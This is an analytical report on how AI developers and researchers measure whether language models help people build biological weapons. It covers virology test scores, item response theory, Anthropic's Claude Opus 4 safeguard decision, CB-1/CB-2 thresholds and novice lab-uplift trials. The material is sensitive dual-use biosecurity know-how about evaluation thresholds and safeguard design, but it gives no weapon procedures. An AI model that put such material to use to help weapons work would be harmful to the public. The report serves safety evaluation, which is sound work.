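This argument depends on equating a model's score with its user's skill. A study by the AI company Scale AI, described in the Hindustan Times, suggests that users can miss out on much of a model's ability. Biology novices who took the test with the help of language models scored 28%, which is better than the experts' 22% but only about half of what the newest models scored alone. The novices may have had older models, which would explain some of the gap. Even so, a beginner who knows too little to recognise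 a good answer may not benefit fully from a model that gives one.

### The latest scores

Scores have kept rising since April 2025. A year later, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and outperformed every expert in the comparison. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously done this in SecureBio's testing. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from June 2026, reports a score of about 54% for the next OpenAI model. The expert percentile can no longer reflect such gains because it has already reached its maximum.

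In July 2026 SecureBio released a revised test with 279 questions, of which 107 need no image. Reflection used only those 107 to compare its own model, Beam, with 12 other models whose weights anyone can download.

| Who took the test | Date | Score | Version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual virologists | 2025 | 22.1% | Original, own specialities | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2025 | 33.6% | Original | SecureBio |
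| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2025 | 37.6% | Original | SecureBio |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | Original | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | April 2026 | 52.0% | Original | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | Original | SecureBio |
| Individual virologists | 2026 | 21.1% | Revised, text only | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Beam | 2026 | 52% | Revised, text only | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
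| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | 56.4% | Revised, text only | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

The last three rows are not directly comparable with the others, because the questions differ and the models did not have to interpret images. The 55% to 61% range in the Hindustan Times may not be comparable either, because the newspaper does not say which version of the test it means. That range is higher than SecureBio's best result for the full original test at the time.

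Reflection's decision shows how much a risk rating depends on the baseline. Beam beat the experts' score by 31 points, yet Reflection rated its biological risk as "Limited" and released the weights. Reflection assessed whether Beam would add materially to the danger from comparable open models, several of which had similar or higher scores. Such a baseline rises whenever a more capable open model comes out.

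### Which questions still tell models apart

Ho and Berg's survey for the research group Epoch AI covered eight companies. Four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing to show whether they had tested their models for biological risk. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg could find out little about the other tests. Companies often left out details that would not have helped an attacker, such as the range of possible scores, and Anthropic expressed one threshold as a multiplier that Ho and Berg could not interpret.

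Most of the public question sets have saturated quickly. Models mostly scored below the expert baselines in early 2023 and clearly above them by mid-2025. But people use "saturated" in different ways. Anthropic called the virology test saturated because its model had outscored the human experts. Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake, because the best model still got more than half the questions wrong and flawed questions were unlikely to account for so many errors. A test that is no longer useful for comparing models with humans can still distinguish one model from another.

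RAND's researchers looked for the questions that still do this. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a method that exam boards use to work out how much each question reveals about the people who take a test. An ordinary score counts all questions equally. Item response theory uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question, both on the same scale. In a common version of the theory, the chance of a right answer is

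P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

If two models have abilities of 1 and 2, and a is 1, they have a 95% and a 98% chance of correctly answering an easy question with a difficulty of −2, so their answers are almost no help in telling which model is better. On a question with a difficulty of 1.5, their chances are 38% and 62%. A few dozen questions like that would usually be enough to tell the two models apart, while hundreds of easy ones might not be. Questions far too hard for both models would help as little as the easy ones.

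Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information about current models, but the difficult ones still do. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. The average score on an old test can therefore rise without showing where models are improving, or stay flat even though they are.

SecureBio's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show a similar pattern. World-Class Biology has 96 free-response questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. On the virology test, it scored only about two points more than the pre-release version of GPT-5.5. World-Class Biology now separates these two models better, but a lack of such obscure knowledge is probably not what holds beginners back.

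### Whether a written test can stand for laboratory skill

The main objection to all these tests is their weak construct validity. SecureBio's virology test contains good questions about laboratory work but doesn't require test-takers to do any. Ho and Berg describe two things that such tests leave out and that sceptics think matter most. One is manual skill, which people acquire by doing experiments and getting them wrong. The other is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to get without attracting attention. Cai (2025), a member of SecureBio's team, adds in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the virology test covers only single questions and answers, whereas someone in a laboratory would consult the model repeatedly.

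Ho and Berg do not fully accept the sceptics' case. Expert virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as much more important than the other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. Ho and Berg conclude that the tests make it plausible that a model could help an amateur develop a weapon, but are not strong evidence that it could.

SecureBio accepts much of the objection and writes that the link between test scores and potential harm is "poorly understood". It defends written tests on the grounds that laboratory trials are expensive and slow, so researchers might repeat them once a year but not for every new model. It compares written tests to experiments on cells in drug research, which are a poor substitute for trials on patients but help researchers decide what to do next. SecureBio argues that anyone who dismisses such tests altogether is asking for evidence that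 the field cannot supply as quickly as it needs to.

That is a good reason to run the tests. SecureBio also claims that they can rule out dangerous capabilities, but this claim is harder to apply to the Virology Capabilities Test. A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it could. A model may have refused to answer, or lacked tools that a determined user would provide. Claude Opus 4, for instance, refused over 90% of the questions on a related SecureBio test about dangerous pathogens. SecureBio recognises this problem and warns that wrongly declaring a model safe would be far worse than a false alarm.

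The test also came too late to provide much reassurance about the leading models. The first model to beat the median expert, Gemini 1.5 Pro, came out in February 2024, fourteen months before SecureBio published the test. By then the test was most useful for warning of danger, the purpose for which a written test provides the weakest evidence.

SecureBio's account describes arguments from first principles, interviews with experts, forecasting exercises and a simple demonstration at the White House as "surprisingly effective" in getting people with a security background to take the risk seriously. These arguments brought the post's author and many others into the field and justified investing in better evidence. In the developers' account, then, an existing concern led to the measurements, which supports the third version of the explanation for why biology became a priority. The test then gave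 companies and legislators a number to quote for that concern.

SecureBio proposes making that number more meaningful by basing cheap tests on the results of a few laboratory trials, as Karnofsky did. Researchers would also check whether the scores correlate with success in the lab. But this requires trials in which models make a measurable difference, and in the largest trial published by early 2026, novices with AI did no better than novices with only the internet.

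## Claude Opus 4 and the safeguards activated after its biological tests

Most companies that published biological test scores in 2025 did not say what score would oblige them to act. Anthropic came closest to specifying one when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Alongside the model, it published the test results and many of its pass marks, and announced that it had activated stronger safeguards. In the TIME exclusive *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo called the launch the first real test of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

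The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2. It reserved ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain or make CBRN weapons and use them.

### The set of tests

Ho and Berg counted ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Seven of the Claude Opus 4 tests were relevant to ASL-3. The table lists six of these, with results from Anthropic's system card for the model. The seventh was a design task that no model completed.

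| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Scores 5 times the control group's are dangerous, up to 2.8 times acceptable | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% points to it | 83% and 72%, in five attempts |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 | 17 |
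| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Three of four |
| Red-team exercise | None, experts wrote a report | Substantially more risk at some stages, but critical errors remained |

The results in this table do not point to a single decision. The model passed the 80% threshold on one virology task, which indicated ASL-3 by Anthropic's definition. On the weapons questions, it scored far below the threshold and slightly worse than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Anthropic considered the human grading of that test unreliable. The planning trial result was within the acceptable range.

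The other three tests concerned ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was still far from that level. One of these tests had no human baseline, so Anthropic compared the model with its predecessor. The company admitted that this method can miss a dangerous change if each model is only a little better than the last.

All ten tests were about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own because it was prioritizing biological risk, and it relied on a US government agency for nuclear and radiological testing.

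### The planning trial

Anthropic recruited participants through two contractors and gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards, either Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned people to groups at random, or whether the graders knew who had used Claude.

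The control group scored 25% on average, people with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divided each Claude group's score by the control group's to get a multiplier, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Everyone in the trial made at least one critical error, but the Claude users made substantially fewer than the control group, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

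In that post Anthropic presented the trial as an update to RAND's 2023 trial, which had found no significant difference between plans written with and without chatbots. The models had certainly improved since then, but the trials also differed. RAND's participants had to work around refusals and had seven weeks to do their own research, while Anthropic's had an unrestricted model and two days. A chatbot is likely to help more when time is short, so the different designs may explain some of the change in results.

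Few other results were available for comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven companies and credits only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

The multiplier of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company called it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3. That was a fair judgment given how small the trial was. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the multiplier would have been 2.86 with no change in the Opus 4 group's plans. Anthropic reports a spread of 13 percentage points around both averages. If that is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% range for the multiplier is roughly 1.7 to 3.7.

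The result also depended on the rubric. In February 2025 Anthropic reported a multiplier of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After Deloitte revised the rubric, the same model's multiplier was 1.53. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's result in the same proportion, its multiplier would have been about 3.5, well outside the acceptable range. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the new rubric is better, because the company has not published either version.

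### Five times 25%

Ho and Berg noticed that if scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached the danger level, which was five times the control group's score. The control group scored 25%, so the highest possible multiplier was 4. A multiplier of 5 would have been possible only if the control group had scored 20% or less.

Anthropic gave an alternative danger level, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg suggested that it might mean the gain divided by the score with the model:

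raw uplift = (score with model − control score) / score with model

Under this definition, raw uplift equals 1 − 1/m, where m is the multiplier. When m is 5, raw uplift is 0.8, so the two danger levels are the same. With a control score of 25%, even a perfect score by the participants with Claude would give a raw uplift of only 0.75. If raw uplift instead means the difference between the two scores, those participants would have needed 105% to reach 0.8.

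A rubric that allowed scores above 100% would resolve the puzzle, but Anthropic did not publish the rubric's range of possible scores. Ho and Berg accept that parts of a rubric for weapons plans should stay secret, but the maximum score would not help an attacker. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the danger level was reachable.

The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests where the number came from. Anthropic had worked out the levels of 5 and 2.8 for a "real-world" trial, in which people would actually succeed or fail. A fivefold rise makes sense there because success is rare. If 2 in 100 people would succeed without the model, a fivefold rise means 10 in 100 would succeed with it. Anthropic then applied similar levels to written plans. It thought this was conservative, since writing a plan is much easier than carrying one out.

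This reasoning works only if a multiplier on scores behaves like a multiplier on the chance of success, and there is little reason to think it does. Suppose an attack has two independent steps, and a person's chance of getting each one right equals the average score in the trial. The chance of getting both right would rise from about 6% in the control group to about 40% with Opus 4, more than a sixfold increase. With more steps, the increase would be larger. But a person who cannot obtain materials or do the laboratory work will fail with or without a good plan, and in that case the real multiplier could be close to 1. Anthropic says it uses a probabilistic model to translate trial results into real-world uplift and is unsure of the translation.

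The earlier system card also included a simpler threshold, which Anthropic had set before the trial. An average score of 80% among participants with the model would indicate ASL-3 capability. With a control score of 25%, a score of 80% is a multiplier of 3.2, so a model could have reached this threshold while staying well below the danger level of 5. Anthropic's account of the Opus 4 trial does not mention the 80% threshold.

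### The decision and what it required

Anthropic had largely made the decision before it had these results. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet the company decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections, even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted them working before they were needed, and expected to improve them through use.

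So the 2.53 cannot have prompted the original plan, though earlier numbers probably did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved on several biological tests, and Anthropic had warned at the time of a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3. The Opus 4 results then gave the company no reason to change the plan. Some outside experts who questioned Opus 4 also reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

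The tests may have mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-2. It scored lower than Opus 4 in the planning trial and on both virology tasks, and without those results the company would have had trouble justifying different safeguards for two models launched on the same day. But Anthropic disclosed that participants in the planning trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which was probably less capable than the released one.

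Anthropic never found that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It called the activation precautionary and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. But its policy required the higher level of protection for any model that it had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

The ASL-3 activation had two parts. The first required the public version of the model to have safeguards that would withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that read users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful content as it appears. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also monitored conversations afterwards, paid outsiders to report weaknesses, and allowed exemptions for vetted users such as researchers.

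ASL-3 also required strong protection against theft of the model's weights, since a thief could run the model without any safeguards. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. Staff needed a second person's approval to access the weights, and Anthropic limited outgoing data to make the weights, which are a large file, slow to steal. The standard required protection against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not against governments that target Anthropic specifically or insiders with the most access.

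These measures were a manageable burden. Anthropic expected them to raise computing costs moderately and to block some questions wrongly. The safeguards were ready at launch, so the company could admit doubt about Opus 4 without delaying the model. The same admission would have been much harder about a threshold that required the company to stop, and Karnofsky later described internal pressure around thresholds of that kind.

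Ho and Berg thought the activation was largely justified, although they found the tests weak and the decision process opaque. They agreed with Anthropic that the results could not rule out the danger. This case supports the more modest version of the measurability explanation. Biology was already the priority, and test results influenced when Anthropic activated costly safeguards and for which model.

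### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI reached a similar decision two months later. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer, and treated it as "High" in biological and chemical capability under its safety framework. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the threshold for High. It applied the safeguards anyway, including extra monitoring of conversations about biology.

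The two companies' thresholds are similar. Ho and Berg describe both as the ability to meaningfully help people with few resources and a moderate scientific background. OpenAI had published no counterpart to Anthropic's figures of 2.8 and 5, but it also gave a precautionary rating to a model that it could not show to be dangerous. It seems to have needed only general evidence that models were improving and a rule that allowed it to act under uncertainty, not an exact danger level.

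### CB-1 and CB-2

In February 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reorganised the policy around a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the fifth version in less than five months.

The new policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the policy, gives it almost the same definition as the old ASL-3 threshold, which was significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, but limits it to weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The summary adds that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, had probably crossed this threshold, partly because the model could save even experts substantial time. CB-2 covers novel weapons, which could be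 worse than any that exist.

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that its models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and it introduced protections against both kinds of risk.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had changed the definition of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to satisfy, because a model could greatly help a well-funded team without replacing the best specialists in the world. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed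 the definition to avoid a finding, and the company added safeguards anyway. But test scores alone couldn't settle whether Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2, because someone first had to decide what CB-2 meant.

### Warning levels and fixed criteria

One critic of the June decision argues that thresholds of this type have a built-in bias toward finding that a model falls short. Showing that a model has crossed CB-2 requires evidence that it can help at every stage of making a novel weapon, and no company can ethically run that experiment. A company can show that the model has not crossed the threshold by pointing to a single stage where its help is missing or uncertain. Even people acting in good faith will therefore tend to conclude that the model falls short. Any safeguards the company then adds are voluntary, and it can remove them at will.

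The critic would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines but add warning levels between them. Each level would cover one obstacle to building a weapon and use something a company can measure, such as how long people in a trial take to finish a task or how much expert correction they need. The company would commit in advance to a safeguard for each level. Companies would then be required to act on partial evidence, as Anthropic chose to do with Opus 4. The proposal does not set the levels, so someone would still have to decide, for example, how many hours saved are too many.

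In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to settle such questions before collecting any data. The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had 527 people with limited scientific training write attack plans for all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Some used only public tools such as a search engine, and some could also use an unreleased AI model from the start. Others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

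Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if the improvement is statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and is at least 10% of the measure's scale. It must meet both conditions for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. The full definition of a dangerous model adds further conditions, including that the plans have a high enough estimated chance of success.

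This rule avoids the 125% problem, because a model can gain 10% of a scale from almost any starting point. It also prevents arguments about which comparison counts, like the one between OpenAI and its critics after the company's 2024 trial. The researchers still used judgement when they chose several of the cut-offs in discussion with experts, but they had to do so before they knew the results.

The rule's weakness is that a model has to meet so many conditions at once. In at least one domain, the model significantly improved plans on one comparison and significantly worsened them on the other, which the rule does not count as material uplift. That strictness may be sensible for a scientific claim, but it makes a tripwire more likely to miss a real danger.

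The choice of rule can matter more than the data. In Anthropic's trial, people with Opus 4 scored 38 percentage points more than the control group. If the scale ran from 0 to 100, that gain is almost four times the minimum in Gupta and colleagues' rule and would probably be statistically significant. But Anthropic's multiplier put the same gain in the acceptable range. The trials used different scales and Anthropic did not test revised plans, so we don't know how Opus 4 would have done under Gupta and colleagues' full rule.

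Gupta and colleagues measured four risks in the same way and found material uplift only for radiological weapons. Biological plans showed the least uplift. Amazon responded by training the model against radiological requests and updating its content filter, and the model then passed a repeat of the test. This is one study of one model, and a successful biological attack could still do far more damage than a radiological one, but such direct comparisons of all four risks are rare.

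## Laboratory trials with novices

Good written plans and exam scores may not lead to success in the laboratory. Laboratory trials test this directly with harmless tasks, and Karnofsky had ranked them as the closest feasible approximation to the feared act. By February 2026, three groups had each published a trial, with 8, 10 and 153 participants. None found clear evidence that models helped more people finish the work.

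### Two small trials

Anthropic ran the earliest trial in 2024. Eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, and everyone did surprisingly well. With so few people, the trial could have missed even a large effect, and a model cannot add much when people succeed without it. Anthropic tentatively concluded that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than sceptics think, since these beginners coped without a teacher, at least on easy tasks.

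Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government lab, set a harder task in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten of its employees, none with experience of this kind of work, had about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a human protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the o1 group completed the procedure. After a second attempt, the totals were three in the internet group and four in the o1 group. Chemical analysis found the protein in samples from two people in the internet group and three in the o1 group.

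These results are weak evidence that o1 helped. If o1 had no effect, at least three of the four first-attempt successes would still fall in the o1 group about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the totals partly reflect human advice.

The researchers' advice on choosing a task is more useful than their counts. They wanted a task with high "resolution", meaning that almost nobody could complete it without AI, because otherwise the trial has no room to show an effect from the model. Their own task was too easy, and they thought finding one that was both hard enough and realistic would take an immense amount of trial and error.

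### Active Site's trial

Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the only large trial, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

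The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. A warm-up task tested precise handling of liquids, and a final one tested the measurement of genetic material. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, but could not study at home or ask anyone for help.

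The trial avoided several problems of earlier ones. Active Site decided in advance that its main measure would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Active Site also blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search engines, and only four people in that group later said they had used an AI tool.

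Four of the 77 novices who could use models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who could not (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher rates in both groups.

| Core task | Planned, internet only | Planned, with models | Actual, internet only | Actual, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
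| Producing the virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The models may have helped people grow cells. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average, though the difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the others, which was a significant difference. Hong and colleagues did not correct for having tested several tasks, so the apparent benefit could be due to chance.

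The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of these were reached by a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the steps come in sequence and the same people attempted them. A group that starts well will tend to stay ahead at later steps.

### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could detect only a large effect. Given five successes in the internet group, at least 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant (p = 0.041, compared with 0.064 for 12 successes). Thirteen is 17% of the group, or about 2.6 times the success rate without models. If the models had doubled people's chances, about ten of the 77 would have succeeded, and the trial would probably have reported no significant effect.

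Hong and colleagues similarly calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%. The chances are somewhat lower under the stricter test they used on the actual results.

The 95% range for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. In percentage points, the range is from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better. The trial is good evidence against the 21.6-point gain its designers had planned for, but it provides little evidence for or against a five-point gain.

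A gain of that size could still matter. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had assumed in his 2025 model of bioterrorism that AI would raise the share of science and engineering graduates able to do the laboratory work by 10 percentage points. That is above the top of the trial's range. But most of the trial's participants had not yet graduated, and their tasks were simpler than those in his scenario.

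Anthropic first worked out its multipliers of 2.8 (acceptable) and 5 (dangerous) for trials of this kind. Even the top of Active Site's range was below 2.8, so by that standard the models of mid-2025 were just inside the acceptable zone. The comparison is rough, because participants could switch between three companies' models and none of the tasks involved making a weapon.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. The model treats the result on each task as partial evidence about the others and allows for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%. They ran this analysis only after the main comparison had proved too weak, so its result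 is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a finding.

The statistical model estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the full core sequence by 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.42 would suggest that AI nearly triples the chance of completing three tasks, but that calculation wrongly assumes success on one task is independent of success on the others. If it were independent, only about 2% of the model group and 1% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual rates were several times higher, partly because people could attempt the virus only after succeeding with the cells, but probably also because the same few able people did well at everything.

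### Hands-on skill and wrong answers

The obvious explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that a chatbot cannot teach. The trial provides some evidence for this, since participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some techniques better by watching than by reading.

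But the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. Growing cells is a standard example of a task that depends on tacit knowledge, because it requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells look healthy. Yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it, and the models seemed to help most on this task.

The main obstacle was assembling DNA. Fourteen people with models produced the virus, compared with nine in the internet group, but only four of those fourteen and five of those nine also completed the DNA task. Active Site supplied the DNA needed for the virus, so people could produce it without completing the DNA task. That task required them to analyse genetic sequences and choose the right materials, and the models often gave wrong answers on both. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet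 group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Bad information therefore caused at least part of the failure, and better models could correct it.

The low success rate for producing the virus is harder to interpret. It may reflect a lack of skill, but people who took weeks to grow their cells also had less time left to produce the virus.

Participants' own limitations also affected the results. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the trial, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. A photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Over the eight weeks, the model group became less confident that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

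Joe Torres, another senior author, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has recorded the oral history of Cold War bioweapons programmes, argues more generally in the same article that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. If she is right, novices will benefit only when models are reliable enough that users don't have to check their answers.

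### Novices at a computer

In the same month, a team from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities published a study that seems to contradict Active Site's. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). According to Scale AI's summary, novices with models also beat specialists on several of the sets.

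Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies, because the range for accuracy on the computer tasks starts almost exactly where Active Site's range for a typical laboratory task ends. The studies measure different things, so one would not expect their results to match, but the gap suggests that much of the benefit disappears when the work moves from the computer to the laboratory.

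The two results are compatible because one study tested written answers and the other tested laboratory work. A novice can finish a written problem by copying a correct answer from a model. In Active Site's laboratory, a novice with a correct answer still had to find the equipment, carry out the step, notice if it had gone wrong and try again, and one wrong sequence could ruin days of work. Active Site's main measure also required the same person to succeed at three tasks, while Zhang's figure gives credit for each correct answer.

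A less convincing explanation is that eight weeks gave people with only the internet enough time to find what a chatbot would have provided at once, which narrowed the gap between the groups. Scale AI found that the advantage of having a model often grew as people spent longer on a problem. The advantage did shrink on a set of long virology tasks, probably because everyone received a key research paper. This suggests that models help partly by finding the right source.

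In both studies, novices got less from the models than they could have. In Zhang's study, the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. Safeguards were not the main reason, since about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses.

### How experts read the result

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict Active Site's results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% success with only the internet and 27% with AI models. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%. Expert opinion had been the main evidence for biological risk in 2023, but in this study specialists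 overestimated both what beginners could do unaided and how much AI would help.

The institute also asked for the probability that accidental or deliberate human activity would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The institute then asked them to imagine a repeat in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, and their median estimate rose to 0.7%. Even a fivefold effect in the laboratory would roughly double their original estimate of the risk, presumably because much else has to happen before a skilled novice causes an outbreak.

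Torres thinks the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Righetti stresses that some novices produced a virus, with or without AI. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests that people with advanced degrees in biology might be more likely to benefit from AI. One possible reason, according to Hong and colleagues, is that experts can ask more precise questions and recognise wrong answers. No published laboratory trial has tested this. In a written exercise, Anthropic found that its recent models helped biologists with doctorates write better protocols much faster, although every protocol still contained a critical error.

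The trial may also understate what models can do for novices. In personal reflections posted on METR's website, Righetti argues that such trials measure the combined ability of the model and its user, and that many users may be slow to learn how to get the most out of AI. Newer models may also have overcome the weakness that held people back. Torres told the Hindustan Times that models released since the trial seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences. On the other hand, Active Site provided a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

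A repeat with newer models would help decide between these readings. Active Site has scheduled one for later in 2026, but no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by early October. After seeing the first results, the forecasters expected about 7% of people using models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one.

### Effect on company policy

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, helped fund the trial, and staff from six AI companies advised on its design and operation. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that the results would be important for its risk assessment.

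Anthropic does not seem to have relaxed anything in response to the result. It published the third version of its safety framework in the same month as the trial, and the ambiguous laboratory study it mentioned then was almost certainly this one. The new framework kept nearly the same threshold for known biological weapons. It is less clear whether the trial influenced OpenAI, Google or any government.

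Timing explains part of this. Anthropic had said it might remove the stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Active Site's trial included Opus 4 and could have been such a test, but its results came out nine months after the model's release. By then Anthropic had released more capable models, and a reassuring result for Opus 4 could not show that those were safe.

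In his post for METR, Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the written tests that companies run on each new model. This would work only for releases a company can reverse. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts if a later trial finds a danger, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. He also thinks companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good ones can take months to develop.

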